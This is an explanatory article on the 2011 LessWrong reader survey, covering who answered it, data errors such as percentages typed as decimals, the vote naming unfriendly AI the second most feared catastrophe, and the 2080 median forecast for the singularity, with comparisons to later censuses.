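# The 2011 LessWrong Survey on unfriendly-AI risk and the date of the singularity

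## What was the 2011 census, and who answered it?

The 2011 LessWrong survey was an online poll of the readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that opened in 2009. Scott Alexander, who posted there as Yvain, ran the poll in late 2011, received 1,090 responses and published the results on 5 December as *2011 Survey Results*. Most of his questions were about the respondents (their age, work, politics and religion) or subjects that readers often argued about on the forum, such as quantum mechanics and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Two questions were about the future of AI. One asked which disaster respondents thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and 180 of them (16.5%) chose unfriendly AI from the list of options. The other asked for the year of the singularity, and the median answer was 2080.

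### LessWrong and unfriendly AI

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about errors of judgement. Yudkowsky's series of essays from those years, known as the Sequences, became the forum's core reading. He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many of the forum's founding members shared his concern about AI, so regular readers were familiar with the subject long before Yvain asked about it in the survey.

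On LessWrong, "unfriendly AI" means a very capable AI whose goals are not compatible with human survival or wellbeing. Such an AI need not be malicious, since it could destroy people as a side effect of skillfully pursuing an unrelated goal. The singularity is a point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. Its outcome would depend heavily on the goals of the machines that brought it about, but a respondent could expect an early singularity and still think a pandemic was a more likely disaster than unfriendly AI.

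About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a catastrophe that met the census's 90% threshold could leave nearly 700 million survivors, and respondents who chose unfriendly AI were not thereby predicting human extinction.

### How Yvain ran the survey

The 2011 census was the second LessWrong survey. Yvain had run the first in the spring of 2009, soon after the forum opened. It received 166 responses, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*. Of those respondents, 160 were men and five were women, and the median age was 25. Many questions allowed free-text answers, which Yvain struggled with. Some people sent him political manifestos, and he could classify the politics of only 138 respondents. In 2011 he kept much of the old structure so that he could compare the answers, and dropped some outdated questions. Turnout in later editions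 ranged from 61 in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016, according to *2022 Survey Results*.

Yvain announced the 2011 questionnaire, an open web form, in a post on the forum. After the first 104 responses, he revised the form in reply to comments. It stayed open for 33 days, but most of the answers came early, and 970 people had responded by 12 November. Yvain promised to upvote anyone who commented that they had taken part, which would add to their karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Several long-time readers wrote that they had created an account for the occasion.

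Little prevented careless or frivolous answers. At least one person filled in the form again after the revisions and asked Yvain to delete the first attempt. Another worried that pressing the enter key had submitted it twice. One respondent gave an age of 1, and another reported spending 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, though a day has only 1,440. Yvain excluded the second answer when he calculated the average time on the site, but less absurd false answers would have gone unnoticed.

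Yvain also released the data, leaving out 160 people who had asked for privacy. He sorted the remaining 930 rows by age to hide when each person had answered. Readers therefore cannot use the file to reproduce the published totals exactly or to separate early answers from late ones. One commenter asked whether the 160 differed from the rest in age or sex, and got no reply.

### The respondents

Men made up 89% of the sample (972 people) and women 8.4% (92). The median age was 25, and half of the respondents were between 21 and 30. Of the sample, 43.1% were students, 38.3% had no degree yet, and 6% (65 people) had a doctorate. About a third (366 people) gave computer science as their field.

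Only 43 respondents (3.9%) gave AI as their field. Some of them may have been studying AI rather than working in it, since the question was about field and many respondents were students. Either way, the answers about AI came overwhelmingly from people outside the field, so the census is a record of what interested readers thought rather than an expert survey.

In *2011 Survey Results*, Yvain counted 253 people (23.2%) who had read almost all of the Sequences, the forum's own essays, 234 who had only glanced at them, and 89 who had never looked at them. Roughly three in ten respondents therefore knew almost nothing of the essays. The median respondent spent 15 minutes a day on the site.

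Probably about half of these people only read the forum and did not post. The exact share is uncertain because Yvain forgot to ask whether respondents had an account. He relied instead on karma, since a positive score shows that a person has posted something and that others have voted for it. 165 respondents reported a score of zero and 406 skipped the question, which left 519 who could be shown to have posted. Yvain presumed that many of those who skipped it had no karma to report. One commenter objected that 519 was a minimum, since some active members may have preferred not to give their score. The objection is fair, but the number was probably not far off, because when Yvain asked directly a year later, 46% of that year's respondents said they read the site without posting.

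### Percentages typed as decimals

Eleven of the questions asked for a probability, including the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. Yvain wanted percentages, so a respondent who thought something 80% likely should have typed 80. Some people typed 0.8 instead, which would be counted as less than 1% in a spreadsheet. Yvain noticed the problem with very small entries, where he could not tell whether .01 meant 1% or 0.01%, but he did not pursue it further.

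A commenter then estimated how common the mistake was. In the public file, 108 of the 930 respondents had no probability answer greater than 1. Of these, 56 had left every probability question blank. The other 52 had given only answers between 0 and 1, and they make up 6% of the 874 people who answered at least one such question. Most of the 52 must have been using decimals, because anyone who answered the whole list in percentages would have had to give humanity a 1% chance or less of surviving the century to be in this group. A few may have meant what they typed; for example, somebody who answered only the question about God, and put 0, would also be counted here.

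This lowers every mean. If 6% of the answers count as almost nothing, the published mean is about 94% of what it should be. The commenter proposed multiplying it by 1.06, or correcting or excluding the 52 people's answers. For survival to 2100 without a catastrophe, multiplying raises the mean from 67.6% to about 71.7%. Medians change much less. The misread answers all fall to the bottom of the ranking, but about half of them belonged in the lower half anyway, so the midpoint moves by only about three places per hundred answers.

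Neither of the two AI questions is affected. One was a choice from a list and the other asked for a calendar year.

### Yvain's claim about rationalist opinion

The sample had grown more than sixfold since 2009, yet most of the probabilities had moved by only one or two points. Yvain took this as support for treating the results as "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" rather than as the views of one accidental group. People in and around LessWrong commonly call themselves "rationalists".

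The means are easy to set side by side. The last column applies the correction for decimals.

| Proposition | 2009 mean (%) | 2011 mean (%) | 2011 mean × 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true | 55.7 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe | 70.3 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| Intelligent life exists elsewhere in our galaxy | 40.9 | 41.2 | 43.7 |
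| The supernatural exists | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| God exists | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Some revealed religion is true | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| An average person frozen today will be revived | 22.3 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Someone now living will reach the age of 1,000 | 29.2 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| We are living in a simulation | 16.9 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Significant human-caused global warming is occurring | 69.4 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
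| Humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe | 73.1 | 67.6 | 71.7 |

As published, eight of the eleven means lie within two points of their 2009 values, so Yvain described his own figures correctly. After the correction only five do, and three of those are the questions about God, religion and the supernatural, where most people answered close to zero and there was little room for movement. Part of the striking agreement looks like a product of the typing error. (If respondents in 2009 made the same mistake, the older means are too low as well and the gap narrows again.)

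Gaps of three or four points can easily arise by chance, so they do not show that opinion had changed. The 2009 answers on many worlds had a standard deviation of 32.9 points across 166 respondents, which gives the mean a standard error of about two and a half points. The table suggests little more than that the two samples came from similar groups.

On other questions, the respondents differed from those of 2009. Libertarians fell from 45% of those with a classifiable answer in 2009 to 32.3% in 2011, while socialists rose from 12.3% to 26.6%. The wording may explain some of this, because the 2011 form gave the Scandinavian countries as examples of socialism, and one self-described libertarian socialist said he had chosen his answer because of them. But newer readers were also more likely to choose socialism, with 38% of those who had arrived within the past year doing so, compared with 21%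 of those who had been around for two years or more.

The argument from stability is even weaker for the AI questions. Yvain published no count of which disasters respondents feared most in 2009, so the 2011 count can't be compared with it, and the median date for the singularity moved from 2067 to 2080.

Commenters on *2011 Survey Results* pointed out that even if every answer had matched the 2009 survey, this would show consistency, not representativeness. One noted that, besides being rationalists, the respondents had all read LessWrong, knew English, and were willing to complete a long online questionnaire, perhaps out of loyalty to the community or because they had spare time. A second survey that recruits in the same way will select for the same traits. The commenter doubted that rationalists elsewhere would give such high probabilities to many worlds, cryonics or the simulation hypothesis,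 and suspected that the published 2009 results might have influenced some answers. He added that his objection would not apply if Yvain used "rationalist" to mean only a reader of LessWrong.

Another commenter observed that newcomers were not independent of the earlier members, so an initial bias could persist as the forum grew. The referral figures support this. Of the 1,090 respondents, 302 had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Yudkowsky was one of the two main writers, and 196 had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his novel-length fan fiction. These two groups made up 46% of the sample, and agreement among them is weak evidence that they reached their views separately. One commenter doubted that many respondents could name the rivals to the many-worlds theory, which Yudkowsky defends at length in the Sequences. A reader replied that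 the essays had changed his mind honestly, by exposing his bad reasons for rejecting the idea. Both may be right, and in either case the respondents' judgements were not all independent.

Even as a sample of LessWrong's readers, the census has an unknown bias. Nobody knew how many readers there were, so there is no response rate, and people who care most about a website are likely to be the ones who answer a long questionnaire about it. One commenter combined karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into a measure of attachment to the forum, and tested it on 822 respondents from the public file. More attached respondents were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the top risk and expected the singularity sooner, so a different mix of veterans and casual visitors would have changed both results.

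## How many respondents feared unfriendly AI most, and what does that show?

Yvain asked respondents which of eight disasters they thought was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100. Unfriendly AI came second with 180 votes, 14 fewer than a bioengineered pandemic (an outbreak of a disease that somebody has deliberately modified).

| Disaster | Votes | Share of all 1,090 respondents (%) | Share of the 985 votes (%) |
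|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| Ecological collapse | 145 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Asteroids | 46 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

*2011 Survey Results* gives 12.3% for ecological collapse, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%. Yvain probably repeated the figure for economic or political collapse, the next item in his list. The eight counts add up to 985, so 105 people (9.6%) chose none of the options. Some presumably skipped the question, and others may have thought the most likely disaster was missing from the list.

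### The lead for pandemics

An engineered pandemic led AI by only 14 votes, so AI would have come first if eight of the people who chose a pandemic had chosen AI instead. Even between random samples of this size, the difference between two such counts would typically vary by about 19 votes, so the order of the top two could easily have been reversed. AI's 29-vote lead over nuclear war is not much more secure.

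Yvain nevertheless called pandemics "the overwhelming leader", because he added the votes for natural and engineered pandemics, which came to 283, or 26% of respondents. Combining them is reasonable for some purposes, since vaccines and early detection would help against both. But no other disaster was listed twice, and other groupings are just as defensible. Engineered pandemics, AI and nanotechnology are all dangers from new technology, and together they received 420 votes. Nuclear war and the two kinds of collapse received 430. Asteroids and natural pandemics, the only clearly natural disasters, received 135, so most respondents who answered expected the worst danger to come from human activity.

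### What a vote for AI can mean

A vote for AI shows that a respondent thought it was the most likely disaster, but not how likely they thought it was or which disaster they would have ranked second. Someone who thought a catastrophe was almost impossible could still name the most likely one, and their vote counted as much as any other.

Yvain asked respondents for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. The mean answer was 67.6% and the median was 80%, so the mean chance of a catastrophe was 32.4% and the median was 20%. The mean chance of catastrophe is higher mainly because a quarter of respondents gave humanity no better than an even chance. People who typed decimals instead of percentages account for about four points of the difference.

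He never asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and he could not work it out from the two answers he did collect. Suppose two respondents both put the chance of a catastrophe at 32.4%, and both chose AI as the most worrying of the eight causes. One might consider the causes almost equally likely, with AI very slightly ahead, and so give AI a probability just above 4%. The other might think AI the only real danger and give it the whole 32.4%.

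Some people who chose another disaster may also have been more worried about AI than some who chose AI. A respondent could give an engineered pandemic a 16.4% chance and AI 16%, and so vote for the pandemic. The table shows the possible ranges for several levels of overall pessimism.

| Respondent's chance of any catastrophe | Lowest chance of an AI catastrophe if AI is the top choice | Highest chance of an AI catastrophe if AI is not the top choice |
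|---|---|---|
| 10% (three quarters of respondents gave this or more) | just over 1.25% | just under 5% |
| 20% (the median) | just over 2.5% | just under 10% |
| 32.4% (the mean) | just over 4.05% | just under 16.2% |
| 50% (a quarter of respondents gave this or more) | just over 6.25% | just under 25% |

These figures assume that the eight causes cover every possibility and never overlap, which is doubtful. For example, an AI might kill people with an engineered disease, and a political collapse might start a nuclear war. One commenter would have put much of the probability on "something we haven't foreseen". If half of the total belongs to unforeseen causes, the lowest figures for AI fall by half.

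Some people on the forum were far more pessimistic than any row in the table suggests. One commenter's estimates implied only about a 4% chance that humanity would permanently avoid a catastrophe. The commenter reasoned that avoiding one would almost certainly require a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are compatible with human wellbeing, and that an unfriendly AI would probably come first because it would be easier to build. These estimates had no cutoff at 2100, so they aren't directly comparable with the census answers, but they show how strongly a person who voted for AI could believe in the danger.

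It is also unclear how carefully respondents had thought about their overall probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe would probably destroy the facilities that store frozen bodies, so people who expected one should have been more doubtful that cryonics would work. A commenter called Unnamed found no correlation between the two answers. The wording of the cryonics question left open whether to assume that civilization would survive, and respondents may have assumed it would. Otherwise, they had not checked one estimate against the other.

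Yvain was also puzzled, in both 2009 and 2011, that people who thought a catastrophe likely were more likely to believe in aliens. One commenter explained why the two beliefs may be consistent. If intelligent life is common but nobody has seen any sign of it, something may stop civilizations before they spread between the stars, and humanity may not have reached that obstacle yet.

### Attachment to the forum

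Unnamed also found that respondents with stronger ties to LessWrong were more likely to choose AI. Because karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community were correlated, he put them on a common scale and averaged them into one score. After excluding the people who seemed to have typed decimals, he compared the scores of 822 respondents with their answers to about two dozen other questions.

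Unnamed counted a relationship only if a result that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With two dozen tests, that standard has roughly a one in four chance of producing a false positive. He found about 15 relationships, so chance can explain only a few of them.

The finding about AI is imprecise. For questions with several options, he tested whether the answers varied with attachment at all, then "eyeballed" which options differed most. He did not report what share of the strongly attached respondents chose AI, so the effect could be large or modest. These respondents also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. Since they were more pessimistic overall and more inclined to put AI first, they probably also considered an AI catastrophe more likely.

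Persuasion is one possible reason. Yudkowsky presents unfriendly AI as a serious danger, and someone who has read more of his essays has seen more of his arguments. Those arguments may be good, in which case the attached respondents were better informed.

Self-selection would produce the same pattern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read a long series of essays by someone who shares their concern. They also have more reason to stay and post, while those who find the subject silly are more likely to leave. Karma may strengthen the effect, since members may give more upvotes to people who agree with them.

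Unnamed repeated the analysis using only karma and how much of the Sequences respondents had read, and his finding about AI held while his finding about politics did not. Respondents more attached to the community had been more libertarian, but almost entirely because they had been there longer. The earliest members had probably come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. Fear of AI was therefore not explained just by the views of the earliest members. However, the second analysis cannot separate persuasion from self-selection, since either would make heavy readers more worried about AI.

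There is some evidence that attached members did not simply adopt the forum's popular views. They gave cryonics a lower chance of working than other respondents did, which surprised Yvain, although they were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. They could still have followed the group on AI.

To tell persuasion from self-selection, Yvain would have needed to know what people believed before they found LessWrong. One commenter proposed asking next time which beliefs respondents had changed after reading the Sequences, but then noted that a survey of current readers would miss everyone who had read the essays, remained unconvinced and left. Another suggestion was to ask whether people had taken earlier surveys, which would have helped more if Yvain could also have matched their old answers to their new ones. Both processes were probably at work, but the 2011 data can't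 show how much each contributed.

### The argument about the Singularity Institute

One commenter thought the result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because only 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the risk they feared most, even though 38.5% had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. The commenter wondered whether the issue was too hard for most people to grasp, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the crowd was right.

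Most of the heaviest readers did not put AI first. They made up 38.5% of respondents, or 420 people. Even if all 180 AI voters were among them, the other 240 (57%) chose a different disaster or none. If any of the AI voters had read less, that number would be higher.

It is less clear that this counts against the institute. A second commenter replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have taken this as evidence of groupthink. Others disagreed about how much agreement a healthy community should have. One had expected nearly everyone to share Yudkowsky's views on most important things and trusted the community much less after seeing the results, though the disagreement that most surprised this person was about religion. Another answered that such unanimity would have been the real reason for distrust, because echo chambers rarely produce good results.

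Another commenter had expected LessWrong readers to overestimate the danger from AI, since the forum existed partly because of concern about AI. The result made the commenter less sure of this, but they still thought that any bias must run in that direction, and concluded that people should lower their own estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. This doesn't follow from the vote. If loyalty to the forum produced some of the 180 votes, a more neutral group would have cast fewer, but the vote didn't record probability estimates, so it can't show that they should be lower.

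The original complaint also treated the most likely disaster as the most worrisome one. Yvain had encouraged this by calling the top answer the "most feared" risk. A reply pointed out that a person might consider unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad. If worry is probability multiplied by harm, that person would be 500 times as worried about AI but would still choose nuclear war as the most likely disaster.

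Whether an unfriendly AI could be a thousand times as bad as another disaster in the question depends on what counts as harm. Every disaster listed kills more than 90% of humanity, so even one that kills everybody causes at most about 11% more deaths than one that barely meets the threshold. AI could be that much worse only if the loss of all future generations also counts, or if survivors under an unfriendly AI would be much worse off than survivors of a war. Many people on LessWrong did count the loss of future generations when they thought about extinction.

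Another commenter added that worry should depend on whether anyone can reduce the danger. An altruist has less reason to worry about a risk that is inevitable or that capable, well-funded people are already working on, and more reason to worry about a smaller risk that almost nobody works on. A donor could therefore pick a pandemic in the survey and still sensibly give money to the Singularity Institute.

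The question's 2100 cutoff also mattered. Two commenters noted that unfriendly AI depends on a breakthrough that might not come by then, whereas an engineered pandemic might become possible much sooner. Someone who expected the breakthrough after 2100 had good reason to choose another disaster, however dangerous they thought the AI would be. AI probably lost a fair number of votes this way, since a quarter of those who gave a year for the singularity put it at 2150 or later.

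A more unusual defence of the institute was that friendly AI might be the best protection against all the other disasters. Someone asked how a friendly AI could be powerful enough to save humanity in a world where an unfriendly one was not a major threat. In reply, a commenter described a case with four assumptions:

1. Without advanced AI, other problems will kill everyone in 2100.
2. If an unfriendly AI comes first, it will kill everyone.
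3. If a friendly AI comes first, and before 2100, it will save everyone.
4. A friendly AI is not particularly harder to build than an unfriendly one.

In this case, if people do nothing about AI, the other problems, not unfriendly AI, kill them, so friendly AI is their only hope. The person who had asked accepted this answer. The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If unfriendly AI is much easier to build, as the commenter with the 4% estimate believed, trying to build a friendly one could cause the disaster its builders wanted to prevent.

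One commenter supposed that friendly AI was 50 years away and that some other dangers might arrive within 10 or 20. People would then have to deal with those dangers by other means, or they might never build friendly AI. The commenter still thought it sensible for a few of the world's seven billion people to start early on such a hard problem.

On balance, the replies were more convincing than the complaint. The institute needed supporters who thought unfriendly AI was a serious danger and that too few people were working on it, even if they thought something else was more likely to cause a catastrophe before 2100. Yvain asked which catastrophe was most likely, so the 16.5% is a poor measure of how well the institute had made its case.

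### Later uses of the pandemic result

In June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a commenter linked to *2011 Survey Results* in a thread about why LessWrong had no discussion of gain-of-function research in 2013 and 2014. In this research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or deadly, usually to learn how dangerous it might become. An accident could start the kind of pandemic that topped the list of feared risks in both *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results*.

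Nearly a fifth of the census respondents who chose a disaster chose engineered pandemics, so the missing discussion of them is harder to explain by a lack of concern. But respondents could rank engineered pandemics first without going on to study them, or knowing of any particular line of research that might cause one. The forum also had far more to read about AI, since its core essays came from an AI theorist.

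## When did respondents expect a singularity, and what does the median mean?

Yvain asked respondents to name a year such that there was "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after that year", and to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. The median answer in *2011 Survey Results* was 2080. A quarter of those who gave a year put it at 2050 or earlier, and a quarter at 2150 or later.

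The question did not define the singularity, and forum readers meant different things by it, so two respondents could agree about the technology and still give different years. *Survey Results*, Yvain's write-up of the 2009 survey, reports that of the 114 people who preferred one of two versions, 85 chose Yudkowsky's, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and 29 chose Hanson's, in which the economy starts to grow far faster, probably because of software copies of human brains. In 2011 one respondent asked whether the singularity would begin when AI reached human level, and expected the change to be fairly gradual. Another thought the idea nearly meaningless because every definition amounted to a point beyond which nobody can imagine the future, and that point moves further away as people approach it.

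### Huge answers and blank ones

Yvain called the mean useless "because of the very high numbers some people put in". If five people answer 2040, 2060, 2080, 2120 and 2200, their mean is 2100 and their median is 2080. If the last person instead answers 28,493, as one respondent did in 2011, the mean rises to about 7359 but the median stays at 2080.

The same thing had happened in 2009, when the mean was 9,899. Yvain attributed this to one person who answered 100,000, but that answer is too small to explain the mean by itself. If 100 people answered and the other 99 averaged 2100, the mean would have been about 3,080. Either there were other enormous answers, or this one was larger than he reported. A single answer of 1,000,000 would produce the published mean if about 128 people answered, which is plausible for a survey with 166 respondents.

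One respondent also gave an oddly early date, 1990, and a commenter suggested that this person believed the National Security Agency was keeping an AI captive in its basement. A few joke answers like this hardly affect a median.

Blank answers are a bigger problem, because Yvain did not report how many there were. Suppose a third of all respondents left the box blank, all because they thought a singularity would never happen. They would rank after the latest date, so the midpoint of the whole sample would fall three quarters of the way through the people who gave a date, and the median would be 2150 instead of 2080. If more than half had left it blank for that reason, the median answer would be "never".

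Not all the blanks meant "never", though. One respondent skipped the question because they thought a singularity was less than 50% likely. Others presumably skipped it because they had no idea. The median also includes guesses from some people who had no idea. Two of them said they would have preferred to leave the box blank, but didn't want Yvain to count them as certain that a singularity would never come.

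### Two readings of the question

Several respondents noticed that the question could be read in two ways. They could assume that a singularity will happen eventually and give the year it is equally likely to come before or after, or they could allow for the chance that it never happens and give the year by which it is 50% likely to have happened.

The two readings give the same year only for someone who is certain that a singularity will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a singularity ever happens, with half of that chance falling before 2080, would answer 2080 on the first reading, although they give only a 30% chance of a singularity by then. On the second reading, they would answer with the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, which is well past 2080. Someone who gives a singularity only a 40% chance of ever happening would have no answer on the second reading,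 because the total never reaches 50%.

The table applies both readings to people who agree about when a singularity would happen but disagree about whether it will. Each thinks that if it happens, there is a 50% chance it will be by 2080 and a 75% chance by 2150.

| Chance that a singularity ever happens | Answer if the respondent assumes it happens | Answer if the respondent allows for "never" | Chance of a singularity by 2080 |
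|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2080 | 2080 | 50% |
| 67% | 2080 | 2150 | 33% |
| 60% | 2080 | later than 2150 | 30% |
| 40% | 2080 | no such year | 20% |

One commenter gave a more extreme case, in which the chance of a singularity is 0.03% in each of the next thousand years, or about 26% over the whole period, and each later thousand years has half the chance of the thousand before. The total chance is about 52%, and half of it falls before 3011. Someone who believed this would answer 3011 on the first reading and roughly 7000 on the second. Some of the very late dates that distorted the mean may have come from serious respondents who read the question the second way.

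Respondents interpreted the question differently. One described adding up the probability for each year until the total reached 50%, which gave a much later date than assuming a singularity would happen. Another answered 2350 despite thinking a singularity less likely than not. This person took Yvain's instruction about leaving the answer blank to apply only to people who thought the chance too small to be worth reasoning about.

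The 2080 median therefore means only that half of the people who gave a year gave 2080 or earlier. It is not a forecast that a singularity is 50% likely by 2080, because many of them may have put the chance of one by that year well below half. It is also unclear whether the confusion made the median earlier or later. People who allowed for "never" gave later dates, but the most doubtful of them left the box blank, so they weren't counted. Yvain listed the question as one to fix, and in 2012 he explicitly told respondents to assume that a singularity would happen.

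### Anchoring at 2100

On the original form, a question about catastrophes before 2100 came before the one about the singularity. A commenter warned that this could cause anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they saw earlier. Another reader saw the warning just before taking the survey and assumed that LessWrong members would be immune. But the reader could think only of 2100, tried to counter it with 2090, 2110 and 1776, and finally entered 2100.

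Yvain changed the order after the first 104 responses. He later used a t-test to compare the mean answers from before and after the change, and found no significant difference. He said the trend was "in the wrong direction", presumably because people who saw 2100 first gave slightly earlier dates.

This is weak evidence against anchoring, because a t-test compares means and Yvain had just called the mean of these answers useless. Even if everybody else had written 2100, the answer of 28,493 would give the 1,090 responses a standard deviation of about 800 years. With that much spread, and only 104 people in the first group, the two means would have to differ by about 160 years to count as significant, which is a larger effect than anyone suspected. Yvain may have removed the extreme answers before running the test, but he did not say so.

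The mean is also the wrong thing to compare, because anchoring could pull someone inclined to say 2050 up towards 2100 and someone inclined to say 2200 down towards it, leaving the mean unchanged. It would be better to compare how many people in each group answered 2100, though even this would detect only a large effect. If 20% of the later group had answered 2100, about 28% of the first group would have needed to do so for the difference to be significant.

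The two groups also differed in other ways. The first 104 people were probably keener readers of the forum, and such readers tended to expect an earlier singularity. That could have hidden any tendency for seeing 2100 to push their estimates later. Many later respondents may also have seen 2100 discussed in the comments before taking the survey, despite the changed order. To avoid this, one commenter advised everyone to take the survey before reading further.

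Yvain had chosen a clear cut-off so that anyone with the data could check for a difference, but the reordered public file made the check impossible. Commenters suggested a better design for the next survey, in which a quarter of respondents would see the two questions in one order, another quarter would see them in the other order, and each remaining quarter would see only one of the questions. Random assignment by the software would spread keen readers evenly across the groups.

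Another commenter graphed the dates and described "ugly anchoring at 2100". Others suggested instead that people were rounding, since an answer like 2097 seems to claim a precision that nobody has, or that 2100 is the obvious choice for people who mean "after I'm dead". The median respondent was 25 and would turn 114 that year.

Rounding must account for at least part of the cluster. The quartiles, 2050 and 2150, are also round numbers, which suggests that many people chose those years too, and neither year appeared in the catastrophe question. But rounding and anchoring can both influence answers, and the graph can't show how much each contributed.

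If the mention of 2100 anchored respondents, it can only have made the median later. It could have raised an answer from 2060 to 2100, moving it above the median of 2080, but an answer lowered from 2200 would still have been 2100 or later. Without the mention of 2100, the median would have been 2080 or somewhat earlier.

### From 2067 to 2080

The median in 2009 was what Yvain called "mid-2067", so it moved about 13 years later between the 2009 and 2011 surveys. Measured from the year of each survey, the median date went from 58 years away to 69.

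Chance could explain much of this. The 2009 survey was small, and some respondents probably gave no date. If 120 people gave a date, random groups of that size from the 2011 sample would mostly have medians between about 2070 and 2105. This assumes that the 2011 answers were spread evenly between the quartiles, which is only roughly true. The 2009 figure is just outside that range, so chance is a slightly weak explanation but can't be ruled out.

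The wording may have changed too. In *Survey Results*, Yvain describes the 2009 question as asking for a year in which the singularity "might take place". If the form used similar words, some people may have given a year when a singularity was becoming a real possibility, which would be earlier than the year by which they gave it even odds. But this is a paraphrase, and one reader who later compared the surveys thought the 2009 question had the same ambiguity as the 2011 one.

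A change in membership probably best explains why the median moved. Unnamed found that members more attached to the forum expected the singularity sooner. The 2009 respondents, all early members, spent an average of 31 minutes a day on the site, compared with 21 minutes for the 2011 respondents. If the newcomers were less attached and expected a later singularity, the median would have moved later even if none of the earlier members had changed their minds.

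Unnamed's result gives this explanation only limited support, because it was statistically significant only after he capped the extreme dates, and he did not report how many years separated the most and least attached members. A more direct test would compare 2067 with the median for 2011 respondents who had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias. If their median was also close to 2080, changing membership would not be the main reason for the difference.

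Unnamed also found that attached members were more likely to give a date, so they have more weight in the 2080 median than in the sample as a whole. If casual readers had answered as often, the median would probably have been later.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people suspect that predictions about the singularity reflect the hopes of the people who make them. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they are likely to die, so that they can benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the pattern.

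A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* thought the census might count against the law. According to an actuarial table, a 25-year-old could expect to live about 52 more years. The commenter rounded this to 50 and estimated that the typical respondent would die in 2061, 19 years before the median date for the singularity. Either respondents were optimistic about living longer, or they were not fitting their predictions to their lifetimes.

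Several people replied that respondents might expect to live longer than the table suggested, because some had long-lived families and educated people with good incomes live longer than average. One 43-year-old had calculated his own life expectancy as 92. Another reply was that the table assumed death rates would stay at their 2007 level, while medicine would probably improve. The first commenter answered that progress at older ages had been slow. Over the 20th century, the life expectancy of a 65-year-old had risen by only six years, and that of a 75-year-old by about four. At that rate, medical progress would not close a 19-year gap by 2080.

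A stronger reply was that "lifetime" could mean a long life rather than an average one. Someone who hopes to see the singularity needs only a date they could plausibly live to see, and many people know somebody who reached 95. A respondent aged 25 in 2011 would turn 95 in 2081, so on this reading the median of 2080 fits the law almost perfectly. Because the conclusion depends entirely on which meaning is used, the two medians are poor evidence for or against the law.

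They are also poor evidence because the law concerns individuals, and a median of 2080 could come from a group in which very few people chose a date near the end of their own lives. At least a quarter of the dates given were 2050 or earlier, when a typical respondent would be 64 at most. At least another quarter were 2150 or later, which almost nobody could expect to see without much longer human lifespans. One commenter also asked whether the people who gave a date were the same age, on average, as those who did not.

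To test the law properly, one would subtract each respondent's birth year from the year they gave and check whether the results cluster around 80 or 90. If the law holds, older respondents should also give earlier dates, since they have less time left. Yvain did not report the link between age and date, but he found that older respondents were less likely to believe that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000. One would expect the opposite if people believed in such things mainly because they were running out of time.

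## How do the answers compare with later censuses and other forecasts?

In the censuses from 2012 to 2016, unfriendly AI came second or third among the feared disasters, and the median date for the singularity stayed between 2080 and 2090. By 2022 the median had dropped to 2043. Recent forecasts also put advanced AI much earlier than 2080, although most of them are about something narrower than a singularity.

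### Who ran the later censuses

Yvain ran the next three censuses, which received 1,195 responses in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. Ozy helped with the statistics in 2013 and 2014. By 2016 many readers had moved from the forum to blogs and other sites. That year ingres (2016) took over, extended the census to this "diaspora" and received 3,083 responses. Only about 300 people responded in 2017, and 61 in 2020.

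A member called Screwtape, also known as Skyler, then revived the series, which drew 186 responses in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Another edition followed, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). Alexander also surveys the readers of his own blogs, and 5,975 people took part in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

### What Yvain changed after 2011

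Yvain listed his mistakes in the 2011 form in a comment under *2011 Survey Results* and asked readers to suggest changes there. In 2012 he filled the gap about accounts by offering five answers, ranging from having no account to having posted on the main page. He also reworded the ambiguous singularity question.

At a commenter's suggestion, he also asked whether respondents had taken an earlier survey. In 2012, 458 said yes and 559 said no, so about half the sample was new. Because readers had ridiculed the high self-reported IQs, he added questions about scores on American college admission tests. He still allowed only one answer to the disaster question.

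Fewer people typed decimals instead of percentages in later surveys. Later forms asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, so that organisers could spot anyone who typed 0.5 instead of 50. In 2024, four of 261 people (1.5%) did so, compared with about 6% who seem to have used decimals in 2011.

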